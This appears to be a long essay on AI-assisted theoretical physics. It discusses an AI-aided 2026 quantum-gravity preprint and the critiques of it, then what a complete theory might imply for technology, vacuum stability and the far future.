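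Later methods get around the theorem by changing one of its assumptions. They don't specify how to weight the particles' fields when adding up all the possibilities, and these weights, known as the measure, have to respect the symmetry behind the forces. This is possible only if the anomalies cancel, as they do for the known particles. Craig's October 2026 paper is about choosing the measure and is a step towards defining the Standard Model exactly. A full definition also needs a proof that the results approach ordinary physics as the grid gets finer, and even then a computer might not be able to do the calculations.

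### A quantum theory of gravity written with Astra

On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, posted an 83-page preprint that made much larger claims. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum version of general relativity for empty spacetime. He credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop several of the calculations and proofs over many months, using about 400 million tokens, roughly eleven times what Astra used for all 50 of Raju's problems. He doesn't specify which steps came from Astra. OpenAI provided the computing, and *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chandrasekaran also works on OpenAI's reasoning team.

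The theory describes a causal diamond, which contains all the points in spacetime that can receive a signal from one event and send a signal to a later one. Two cones of light rays form its boundary and meet in a closed surface called the corner.

Einstein's equations restrict how gravity can be arranged even at a single moment, so a theorist can't choose the starting data freely. On a light cone these restrictions become ordinary equations along each ray, and Chandrasekaran solves them exactly. That leaves the pattern of gravitational waves along each ray and some facts about the corner, such as its area, and he turns only these into quantum variables.

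Gravitational waves slow the spreading of a bundle of light rays, an effect called focusing, so the rays have to travel farther before the bundle reaches a given area. Chandrasekaran uses the distance travelled, suitably defined, as a clock. For a round corner of radius $R$ the reading is

$$u = R\int_\epsilon^1 e^{\Xi(v)}\,dv$$

Here $v$ is the bundle's radius as a fraction of $R$. It starts at a small value $\epsilon$ because he cuts off the tip of the diamond. $\Xi$ is the focusing so far, which is never negative in classical gravity. Without waves, the clock's reading is $R(1-\epsilon)$. Any waves increase the reading, so an upper limit on it also limits the size of the corner. If $\epsilon = 0.1$, a limit of 9 metres on the reading means that $R$ is at most 10 metres.

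Chandrasekaran draws three main conclusions from this.

**Finite amplitudes.** The standard approach to quantum gravity expands every quantity in powers of Newton's constant $G$ and gets infinite answers. Chandrasekaran argues that focusing suppresses the contribution of very short waves, so the answers are finite if one doesn't expand. A simple integral shows how this can happen:

$$\int_1^\infty \frac{dx}{x(1+Gx)} = \ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

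The total is finite for any positive $G$. But expanding the integrand gives $1/x - G + G^2x - \dots$, and each term has an infinite integral.

Chandrasekaran concludes that a diamond with a limit on its clock has finitely many independent states. If it had infinitely many, then infinitely many of them would have nearly the same corner area, because the limit also caps that area. But gravitational waves on the two sides of the corner are correlated, and the correlation changes if one side moves relative to the other. States with nearly equal areas could not reproduce this change.

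**Black hole entropy.** He uses the finite set of states to recover the standard formula, in which a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its surface area in Planck units. He also gets a small correction that Ashoke Sen had found by another method. This agreement is a useful but limited check, because Sen's correction depends only on low-energy physics, so every theory that reduces to general relativity should reproduce it.

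The theory includes no matter. Chandrasekaran also defers calculating the probability that two gravitons scatter off each other, which he calls "an important test" of the theory. General relativity already predicts the answer at low energies, so the calculation could show whether the theory contains ordinary gravity without an experiment.

### Whether the states exist

Four days after the preprint appeared, Christopher Mogni (2026) argued in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* that Chandrasekaran had not shown that a diamond has any states, or that their number is finite.

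Quantum fields can never be completely still. Mogni considers pairs of narrow wave packets along one light ray. The uncertainty principle gives each pair a minimum amount of focusing. Halving the packets' width doubles that minimum and fits twice as many pairs along the ray, so the total minimum quadruples. As the packets get narrower, the total grows without bound, and so does the lowest possible clock reading, until no state is left below any given limit on the clock.

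Chandrasekaran had estimated that such states exist, but at a fixed level of detail. Mogni uses a simple fraction to show why this matters:

$$\frac{N}{L+N}$$

Roughly, $N$ is the level of detail, $L$ is the limit on the clock, and the fraction is how much of a state that limit removes. With $N$ fixed at 1,000, the fraction approaches 0 as $L$ grows, so almost the whole state remains. But a continuous spacetime requires $N$ to go to infinity first, which makes the fraction approach 1 for every $L$, so none of the state remains.

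Mogni proved this for weak waves on a fixed, perfectly round background. In the full theory, the waves and the corner influence each other, which might cancel the effect. He conjectures that it doesn't, and gives a mathematical condition that any surviving state would have to meet.

Physicists often subtract such fluctuations. Doing so here would allow negative focusing, and the cap on the corner's area would no longer follow. In a simplified version of the clock, Mogni finds infinitely many states with readings below any limit set above the minimum. He adds that the wave packets used to obtain this result give unlimited readings on the exact classical clock, so the result doesn't settle what happens in the full theory.

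The argument for finitely many states has a separate gap. It compares the diamond as a whole with a sum over states at the corner. Once the area has a ceiling, each state adds at least some fixed amount $c$ to the basic version of this sum, and at most 1. With $d$ independent states, the sum $S$ therefore satisfies

$$c\,d \le S \le d$$

So $S$ is finite only if $d$ is finite, and assuming a finite sum amounts to assuming the conclusion. Mogni suggests ways to establish independently that the sum is finite. One is to calculate a single positive probability for the whole diamond and show that the sum over states reproduces it.

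Chandrasekaran has since expanded the preprint to more than 100 pages. The longer version still lacks a fully rigorous proof that states with finite clock readings can approximate every state of a given area, which Chandrasekaran acknowledges "remains to be done". In Mogni's simplified case, no states with finite clock readings exist. Whether they exist in the full case is still an open question, and the main results about entropy and discrete areas depend on the answer.

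### Three checks for a candidate theory

Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London had responded even sooner. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but says the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He proposes three quick checks for any candidate and thinks this one fails them all:

- **Does it get black hole entropy by counting states?** Oppenheim says the paper uses an older, indirect method instead. He also objects that its proof of finitely many states assumes a finite sum, which is essentially Mogni's point.
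- **Does it have the symmetry of general relativity?** The laws should not depend on how one labels the points of spacetime. According to Oppenheim, the paper assumes this as an axiom and doesn't show that any theory satisfies its axioms.
- **Does it reduce to general relativity in the classical limit?** He says the argument relies on an operator for the energy that the paper never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solved one minor obstacle, avoided seven, assumed six away and didn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not verify every detail of their assessment.

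He works on a rival theory himself, and some of his criticism applies to every attempt to turn general relativity into a quantum theory. One of these objections concerns the order of multiplication. In classical physics, position times momentum is the same in either order, but in quantum mechanics $xp - px = i\hbar$. The classical quantity $x^2p^2$ therefore has several quantum versions, and two reasonable ones differ by a constant:

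$$x\,p^2\,x - \left(\frac{xp+px}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\hbar^2}{4}$$

Different choices can lead to different theories. Chandrasekaran lists this among his open questions and hopes that the symmetry of general relativity will restrict the choice.

Others disagreed about how much the paper had achieved. *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, quotes Peter Woit as seeing no real progress. Hontas Farmer said that some of the ideas overlapped with earlier work and that the paper made no new testable predictions. The theoretical physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought it made some progress without solving the problem, and noted that a similar paper would have attracted far less attention before AI. Oppenheim was still critical on 6 December, when *Jonathan Oppenheim, experto en gravedad cuántica, advierte sobre el supuesto avance* (Campos Ortiz, 2026) quoted him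 as calling the supposed breakthrough a false claim.

Kajuri's view seems the fairest of these. Mogni shows that important claims lack proof but doesn't show that they are false, and parts of the construction may survive. Oppenheim himself thinks the classical part looks sound.

### Checking a proof and checking a theory

Mathematicians did not need a similar debate about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof assistant could check it. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is much easier than checking the whole proof. People have more to check in a theory of physics.

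| What needs checking | Riemann hypothesis | A theory of quantum gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Do the conclusions follow from the assumptions? | A proof assistant can check every step | A proof assistant could do the same, once someone has defined everything precisely |
| Does anything satisfy the assumptions? | Mathematicians already accept the axioms | Someone has to prove that the theory exists |
| Do the assumptions describe our world? | The question does not arise | Only observations can show this |

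Oppenheim says that physics has nothing like Lean, a proof assistant. This is true of theories as a whole, but Lean could still have helped here. Mogni's objections are mathematical, and Lean would not accept an estimate at a fixed level of detail as a proof for continuous spacetime. But physicists often work with quantities nobody has defined rigorously, such as sums over all possible shapes of spacetime. Translating an argument like Chandrasekaran's into Lean could therefore take more work than writing the argument, though AI may make the translation much easier.

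Even a complete formal proof would not settle the last row of the table. A proof assistant could have certified that the prediction for Mercury's orbit follows from Nordström's theory of gravity, but only astronomers' measurements showed that the prediction was wrong.

Oppenheim's checks are useful because they cost far less than an experiment and can eliminate a theory quickly. Passing them would be a reason to take a theory more seriously, as Dawid's arguments are, but it would not show which theory is right. String theory, for example, reduces to general relativity at low energies and gives the right entropy for certain idealised black holes by counting states, but physicists still don't know whether it describes our world.

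Checking also takes time, and AI has made papers quicker to write. The physics blog atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026) complains that nobody has time to read papers any more, then reproduces a long conversation in which Claude explains the preprint and discusses the blogger's doubts. Within two days, people were using one company's AI to examine a theory that another company's AI had helped to write. AI can find real errors, as Astra did in the experts' solutions. But models trained on the same literature may also miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts would be.

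### What physicists think is left for people

Leading theorists already use AI for routine work. Kagan-Kans reports that Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, and that Juan Maldacena uses AI to search the literature and do calculations that would once have been too long. A Turkish physicist said that Claude Opus 5.5 took 10 hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation.

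Physicists disagree about how far AI can advance physics. In *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard says that a paper he wrote with AI may be his most important, "not for the physics, but for the method". At a meeting covered by Physics World, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, disagreed with Schwartz. He said that asking good questions is the essence of being a physicist and is still something only people do. He also argued that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while the best physicists give a different one.

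Ginsberg's claim about consensus is too strong. Astra's results correctly contradicted several experts about their own problems, although this only required more careful calculation than the experts had done. Ginsberg's claim about the choice of questions is better supported. People chose the problem in the gluon work, and atdotde cites a report that Chandrasekaran described his part as choosing the question, setting the physical assumptions and judging the answers.

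Chandra and colleagues agree that people still have to set the direction. In their experience, agents that propose new problems dwell on details that a physicist would find uninteresting. They also find agents poor at abandoning a problem that is too hard for an easier one that is still worth solving. They stress that they can't quantify these impressions and aren't making predictions about future systems. Oppenheim expects AI to come up with its own approaches to quantum gravity, perhaps soon.

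If AI does learn to choose good questions, it will leave less work for theorists but may create more for experimenters. Theories that are easy to produce are useful only if people can tell which are right, and existing data rule out very few theories of quantum gravity. AI could help by working out where rival theories disagree and which disagreement would be easiest to measure, though someone would still have to build the instrument.

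## What a complete theory would imply

Suppose an AI, or anyone else, derived a theory of everything from general principles, and that experiments then confirmed it. How much the theory explained would depend on what kind of theory it was, and its practical effects could be small for a very long time.

### Three possible outcomes

The muon is about 207 times as heavy as the electron, and nobody knows why. A complete theory might treat that number in any of three ways.

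| Kind of theory | Why the muon is 207 times as heavy | Could the universe have been otherwise? | Would the search for basic laws be over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theory with no free parameters | The equations allow no other ratio | Only if its principles could have been different | Yes, except for why those principles hold |
| One set of equations with many possible worlds | It is a local fact, like the length of the Earth's year | Our region could have been | Yes, but people might never finish identifying our world |
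| A theory that still contains unexplained facts | Nobody knows | Yes, as far as anyone could tell | Nobody could be sure |

Einstein wondered whether God had any choice in creating the world. Even a theory without free parameters would not show that the world had to be the way it is, because worlds built on other principles, such as the Game of Life, are also consistent. In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Steven Weinberg hoped for a theory so rigid that any small change would turn it into nonsense, but he did not expect it to be logically necessary. A complete theory might also not determine how the universe began. If quantum chance is fundamental, the same beginning could have led to a universe without the Earth.

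If the equations allow many possible worlds, as those of string theory seem to, physicists would still have to find out by measurement which one is ours. If every possible world exists, the whole collection could not have been different, though our part of it could have been.

A theory that leaves some facts unexplained would be the hardest to call complete, because physicists could not tell whether those facts had no explanation or whether they had missed it. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* (Castellani, 2000) points out that physicists now treat the Standard Model as an effective theory, which is compatible with different views of what lies beneath it. One view is that a theory of everything lies at the bottom. *Bottoms Up* (2022) recounts another, which the philosopher Tian Yu Cao and the physicist Silvan Schweber defended in 1993, that there is no bottom, only an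 endless tower of effective theories. If they are right, any theory that people called complete would be another effective theory with a more fundamental one beneath it.

Different features of physics may have different explanations. In a 2024 interview, Patel's *Adam Brown*, the Stanford physicist Adam Brown, who leads a reasoning team at Google DeepMind, said he thinks quantum mechanics and general relativity are the kind of theory that physics tends towards, though they are not logically inevitable. To him, the muon and the masses of neutrinos seem arbitrary, while other facts, such as the proton being slightly lighter than the neutron, seem necessary for life.

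### Chemistry, life and minds

The equations of a complete theory would not contain most of what people want to know about the world. The solid-state physicist Philip Anderson made the classic case for this in "More Is Different" (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the rest of science from them.

Anderson argued that large systems often settle into arrangements that lack the symmetry of the laws governing them, and that scientists need new concepts to describe such systems. One of his examples was the ammonia molecule, which is small enough to keep that symmetry on average. Its nitrogen atom sits above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms, but the laws do not distinguish above from below, and the atom tunnels back and forth through the triangle about 24 billion times a second. A sugar molecule also has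 a possible mirror image, but it is too large to flip, and living things make nearly all their sugar in one of the two forms. Someone with only the equations could work out that both forms are possible, but not which one living things make.

In "The Theory of Everything" (2000), Robert Laughlin and David Pines pointed out that chemists have had a theory of everything, for their purposes, since the 1920s. It is the quantum equation for electrons and nuclei that attract and repel each other electrically. Chemistry remained hard because exact solutions become impractical beyond about ten particles. They thought no computer would ever change this, but quantum computers now make that view look too pessimistic.

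They also had an argument that does not depend on computing power. In the quantum Hall effect, a thin, cold layer of material in a strong magnetic field has an electrical resistance of

$$R = \frac{h}{n e^2} \approx \frac{25{,}813\ \text{ohms}}{n}$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant, $e$ is the electron's charge and $n$ is a whole number. Different samples, each with its own impurities, agree to about one part in a billion. The details of a sample therefore cannot explain the value. A general principle explains it, and the principle would still hold if the particles obeyed slightly different equations. Someone who knew the exact equations would still have to discover that principle.

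Weinberg agreed that particle physics is little help to a chemist. He defended reductionism as a claim about explanation. If you ask why sugar dissolves, and keep asking why, the answers lead from chemistry to atoms and then to particles and forces, and they don't lead back. So he thought that chemistry has no independent laws. The dispute also involved public money. Weinberg supported the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas, while Anderson opposed it, and Congress cancelled it in 1993.

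Anderson and Weinberg could both be right. A sharper disagreement concerns strong emergence, the idea that some large-scale behaviour does not follow from the basic laws even in principle. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) argues that phenomena are called strongly emergent only until someone explains them, as happened with the rainbow. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) replies that physicists often build a theory of the large-scale behaviour directly, without deriving it from the level below. It criticises Sabine Hossenfelder for suggesting that even election results could in principle be deduced from physics. Physicists do often work this way, but that doesn't show that a derivation is impossible. In some cases they have managed one, such as calculating the proton's mass from the theory of quarks. Deducing an election result,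 though, would also require knowing the state of every voter, which no theory of everything contains.

### Carroll's argument about everyday life

According to the physicist Sean Carroll, people already know the physical laws that underlie everyday life. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, combines the Standard Model with general relativity for weak gravity and calls the result the Core Theory. He argues as follows:

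1. At low energies, any theory that respects quantum mechanics, relativity and the independence of distant events should look like an effective quantum field theory.
2. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 100 GeV per particle. Everyday processes, even counting nuclear reactions in the Sun, involve less than 1 GeV.
3. The known particles could behave differently from what the theory predicts, but at these energies any deviation should be tiny.
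4. Unknown particles may exist, but they must be too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to matter.

The last step relies on a property called crossing symmetry. If a new particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron and an anti-electron that annihilate can create it, so accelerators should have produced it. A particle too heavy for accelerators would have to be rare. If it weighed 1,000 GeV, there could be at most about one in every three litres of nearby space, because any more would outweigh all the dark matter there. A new long-range force is also an unlikely exception. Experiments show that at distances of more than a tenth of a millimetre, any such force between ordinary objects must be weaker than gravity, and the gravity between two people is already far too weak to notice.

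An effective theory includes an estimate of the range over which it holds, which Newton's theory of gravity did not. This makes Carroll's argument stronger than the usual claim that a theory has worked so far.

General relativity turned out to have an everyday use. Clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day because of relativity, and if engineers ignored this, positions would drift by about 11 kilometres a day. The effect is only about four parts in $10^{10}$, but atomic clocks easily detect it. Quantum gravity's typical effect at 1 GeV is about $10^{-38}$, by the same estimate that shows it is undetectable at colliders, and no device is anywhere near that sensitive.

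Carroll thinks the last discovery in fundamental physics with a technological use was arguably the pion, in 1947. Hospitals later tested pion beams as a cancer treatment. Since 1947, engineers have found cleverer ways to use particles and forces that physicists already knew. The neutrino, first detected in 1956, is a possible exception. In 2012 a Fermilab group used a neutrino beam to send a message through 240 metres of rock, but only at a tenth of a bit per second.

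Carroll lists several ways the argument could fail. Some force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produces it but a melon made of the same particles does not. Quantum measurements might follow a hidden pattern instead of being random, as some theories of consciousness suppose. Or the world might not be entirely physical. On this last point, *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) objects to Carroll's earlier statement that a soul acting on a body would overthrow modern physics. It notes that physicists already study quantum fields influenced by a curved spacetime that the fields do not affect in return, and it calls for an equally detailed analysis of souls. The request is reasonable, although nobody has shown that souls have such an influence.

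Technology can also use physics that plays no part in everyday life, because engineers can create conditions that do not occur there. Many grand unified theories predict magnetic monopoles, heavy particles with a single magnetic pole. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that some kinds of monopole would make protons decay on contact. A machine that used them to turn matter entirely into useful energy could meet the world's present demand with about seven tonnes of matter a year. Nobody has found a monopole, and they are probably too heavy to make. But a complete theory would settle whether they can exist, so it might lead to new technology even if Carroll is right about everyday life.

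### Limits on a long-lived civilisation

For a civilisation that lasted billions of years, a complete theory could matter much more. The speed of light is probably the limit least likely to be overturned. Brown told Patel he was 98% confident that in 100 years people would still be unable to communicate faster than light, but he was reluctant to guess about a million years from now. General relativity has solutions with shortcuts through spacetime, but keeping a shortcut open seems to require large amounts of negative energy. A theory of quantum gravity should settle whether that is possible.

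Computation also has a minimum cost. Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ takes at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

of energy, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. This is Landauer's limit, and at room temperature it is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. A computer can avoid erasing information for a while, but it eventually has to erase some to correct its errors. The limit follows from very general principles of thermodynamics, so a deeper theory would probably confirm it. A civilisation could still make computing cheaper by waiting for the universe to cool. If dark energy stays constant, however, space will never get colder than about $2\times10^{-30}$ degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature a joule would erase about $10^{32}$ times as many bits as it does at room temperature, which is a lot but still finite.

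Constant dark energy would also put most galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of space carries them away too fast. Brown puts the cutoff at about 12 billion light years. Standard estimates for a one-way trip at the speed of light are nearer 17 billion, and a sphere of that radius contains less than 5% of the volume astronomers can see.

If dark energy instead faded to zero, there would be no lowest temperature, and more galaxies might come within reach. How much a distant civilisation could do therefore depends partly on whether dark energy is changing, which DESI is trying to find out. A complete theory might predict dark energy's behaviour for all future times, which no telescope can observe.

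### Whether our vacuum is stable

The fields in our vacuum have less energy than they would in any similar arrangement, but a very different arrangement might have still less, like a deeper valley on the far side of a hill. In vacuum decay, a small bubble of the lower-energy state appears by quantum tunnelling and grows at almost the speed of light. The bubble would destroy anyone in its path without warning, since no signal could arrive before it. Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia showed in 1980 that if the energy density inside the bubble were negative, the space there would soon collapse.

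The Higgs field may make our vacuum vulnerable to this. When the field's value $h$ is very large, its energy density is roughly

$$V \approx \frac{\lambda}{4}h^4$$

where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. The value of $\lambda$ changes with energy, and the top quark pulls it down. If the Standard Model holds at all energies up to the Planck scale, current measurements imply that $\lambda$ becomes negative somewhere around $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$ GeV. A state with a huge Higgs field would then have less energy than ours.

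*Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Hiller, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much each measurement would have to change to make our vacuum completely stable. Each row of the table changes one quantity and leaves the others at their best values.

| Quantity | Measured value | Value needed for stability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs mass (GeV) | 125.20 ± 0.11 | 127.85 | 24 sigma |
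| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.1213 | 3.7 sigma |
| Top mass from production rates (GeV) | 172.4 ± 0.7 | 171.10 | 1.9 sigma |
| Top mass from simulated collisions (GeV) | 172.57 ± 0.29 | 171.10 | 5.1 sigma |

The two top-quark masses come from different methods. The one with the smaller uncertainty relies on computer simulations of collisions, and it is less clear how it relates to the mass in the equations. A change of less than 1% in the top's mass would make the vacuum stable. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) puts the threshold for stability at $171.53 \pm 0.42$ GeV, and some of the measurements it considers lie within about one standard deviation of that value. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) also concludes that current data cannot rule out stability. Hiller and colleagues estimate that settling the question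 requires knowing the top's mass to within 0.2 to 0.3 GeV. A future collider for electrons and their antiparticles could reach that precision.

Even if the vacuum is unstable, it should last far longer than the universe's current age of about $1.4\times10^{10}$ years. One version of *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2017) gives a lifetime of $10^{161}$ years. Harvard's *The Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* gives the published figure as $10^{139}$ years, with 95% confidence that the lifetime is more than $10^{58}$ years. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *The Standard Model lifetime is slightly shorter* reports that a group in Slovenia found an error that lowers another estimate from $10^{794}$ to $10^{790}$ years.

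The estimates differ so much because the decay rate is roughly proportional to

$$e^{-8\pi^2/(3|\lambda|)}$$

where $\lambda$ is at its most negative. Changing $\lambda$ from $-0.010$ to $-0.012$ makes decay about $10^{190}$ times faster. Unknown particles or effects near the Planck scale could shift $\lambda$ by more than that, in either direction. A complete theory would therefore be very useful here, because it would replace an extrapolation over many powers of ten with a calculation.

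The vacuum could also conceivably have a much shorter lifetime. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) considers the worry that in a universe that lasts long enough, brains formed by chance would vastly outnumber ordinary observers. This would not happen if the vacuum decayed soon enough, with a half-life of at most 19 billion years. But the argument depends on how observers are counted, which is the measure problem, and other ways of counting them avoid the difficulty without any decay.

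### Cosmic rays and the risk from accelerators

Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked in 1983 whether a particle accelerator could set off vacuum decay. They answered that cosmic rays have already done the experiment many times. The most energetic cosmic rays carry about $3\times10^{11}$ GeV. When one of them hits a proton at rest, the energy available to make new particles is

$$\sqrt{2 \times 3\times10^{11} \times 0.94} \approx 750{,}000\ \text{GeV}$$

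or about 55 times what the LHC produces. Such collisions have been happening for billions of years, and we are still here.

Unfortunately, we would be here to observe the vacuum only if it had survived, however unlikely that was. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoided this problem by using the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose decay destroyed a given region of space once every billion years on average. A region would then be about 60 times as likely to survive for 5 billion years as for 9.1 billion, so most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Using the dates when planets actually formed, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once per 1.1 billion years.

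In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Adrian Kent objected to an early version of their paper. He argued that an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so planets are equally likely to survive their first 4.6 billion years whenever they formed, and we can learn nothing about the danger from the Earth's formation date. Kent is right about asteroids. But vacuum decay also destroys places where planets have yet to form, so the argument works for vacuum decay, and the revised paper relies on the Earth's formation date mainly for that case.

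Tegmark and Bostrom then used a safety report's estimate that dangerous events would occur naturally at least 1,000 times as often as in accelerators. This gives an annual risk from accelerators of at most $10^{-12}$, which they called reassuringly small. Kent pointed out that the factor was only 10 under the report's most cautious assumptions, which would raise the limit to $10^{-10}$. With 8 billion people alive, that is up to 0.8 expected deaths a year, and far more counting future generations. These figures are upper limits, and the real risk may well be zero.

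### Changing the vacuum on purpose

The cosmic-ray argument does not cover deliberate attempts to make a bubble of new vacuum. A collision between two particles is a very poor way to make one, because a bubble requires the energy of many particles in a precise arrangement. Brown thinks a distant civilisation might be able to create that arrangement.

Ignoring gravity, the energy of a bubble of radius $R$ is

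$$E(R) = 4\pi R^2\sigma - \frac{4}{3}\pi R^3\epsilon$$

where $\sigma$ is the energy cost of each unit of surface and $\epsilon$ is the energy saved in each unit of volume. A small bubble is mostly surface and shrinks away. Once its radius exceeds $2\sigma/\epsilon$, growing releases energy and the bubble expands by itself.

Brown's reason for trying is that another vacuum, if any exist, might have almost the same particles and forces as ours but less dark energy. A civilisation that moved into it could reach more galaxies and might avoid running out of usable energy. Brown guesses that making a bubble of this vacuum would take less energy than the $mc^2$ of a human body, but far more than today's accelerators can concentrate. The difficulty would be controlling the bubble, which must not collapse into a black hole and must contain the right vacuum. If the strength of electromagnetism changed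 even slightly, everyone inside might die. If the new dark energy were negative, the universe inside would eventually collapse.

Nobody could test this safely in a laboratory, because the bubble would spread at nearly the speed of light and nothing could stop it. Brown concludes that if such a thing is possible, people will need a government able to prevent it. The worst case he imagines is a power plant that works by operating close to instability. Its owner might accept a one-in-a-trillion risk of destroying everything in return for cheap energy, but with a trillion such plants, a disaster would be more likely than not.

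All of this depends on whether other vacuums exist and whether people can reach them, and a complete theory would probably answer both questions. If both answers were yes, the theory would be dangerous to know, which is perhaps the best reason to think about who should have access to it before anyone derives it.

### When theory is cheap and experiments are slow

In a 2026 lecture described in 凤凰网's *Hinton盛赞，Gemini核心贡献者演讲* (2026), Brown compared AI in science with AI in chess. Chess programs were toys at first, then useful tools, then partners for human players, and finally so strong that a human partner only made them worse. If AI in science develops the same way, he expects AI scientists that work on their own, and later something like an AI Einstein.

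Brown noticed a weakness in the comparison in 2024. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and gets a definite result from each one. He told Patel that if an AI in a data centre came up with special relativity, it could check whether the theory was consistent but would have trouble knowing whether it was right. Patel suggested comparing each candidate theory with existing data. Brown answered that searching only for the best fit would lead to something like epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers once used to predict the positions of the planets.

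Suppose AI produced 1,000 plausible theories in a week. Ten perfectly chosen yes-or-no experiments could single out the right one, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. If each experiment took ten years, running them one after another would take a century. Running them all at once would take ten years but require ten instruments. Brown would not spend \$50 billion on a new collider today, and favours smaller experiments such as BICEP, a telescope at the South Pole that cost tens of millions of dollars. The collider's budget would pay for about 1,000 such telescopes. But small experiments can also mislead. In 2014 the BICEP team announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe, and most of the signal turned out to come from dust in our galaxy.

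A forecast should give separate dates for when an AI writes down the right theory, when physicists have good reason to accept it, and when anyone can use it. These dates could be decades apart. If Carroll is right, when the theory arrives matters little for the economy in the near future. AI could transform medicine, materials and energy by making better use of known laws.

### Theories that people cannot follow

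An AI might also find a theory that predicts well but that no human understands. Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce such solutions fairly soon. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, he calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand. He hopes that other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break the solutions into manageable pieces.

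People could still use a theory they didn't understand. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years, apparently without any geometrical model of the Moon's orbit, and engineers already rely on many programs they don't understand in detail. Physicists could test the theory's predictions, and a proof assistant could verify that it reduces to general relativity and the Standard Model under the right conditions.

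The main danger is using the theory outside the conditions in which people have tested it. The neural network that Vafa and colleagues trained predicted orbits almost perfectly without having learned a law of gravity, and no one could have known this from its predictions alone. People could reduce the danger by asking the AI for simpler theories, each with a stated range and an estimate of its error. Physicists already work this way. Engineers design bridges with Newton's laws, and physicists can use relativity to calculate how small the error is.

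AI could also teach people some of its concepts. Been Kim of Google DeepMind gave chess grandmasters puzzles that illustrated ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, without explaining the ideas. The grandmasters became better at solving such puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had partly understood the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely. Physicists could learn an unfamiliar theory in a similar way, by predicting what happens in simple cases, such as the last moments of an evaporating black hole, and comparing their predictions with the theory's.
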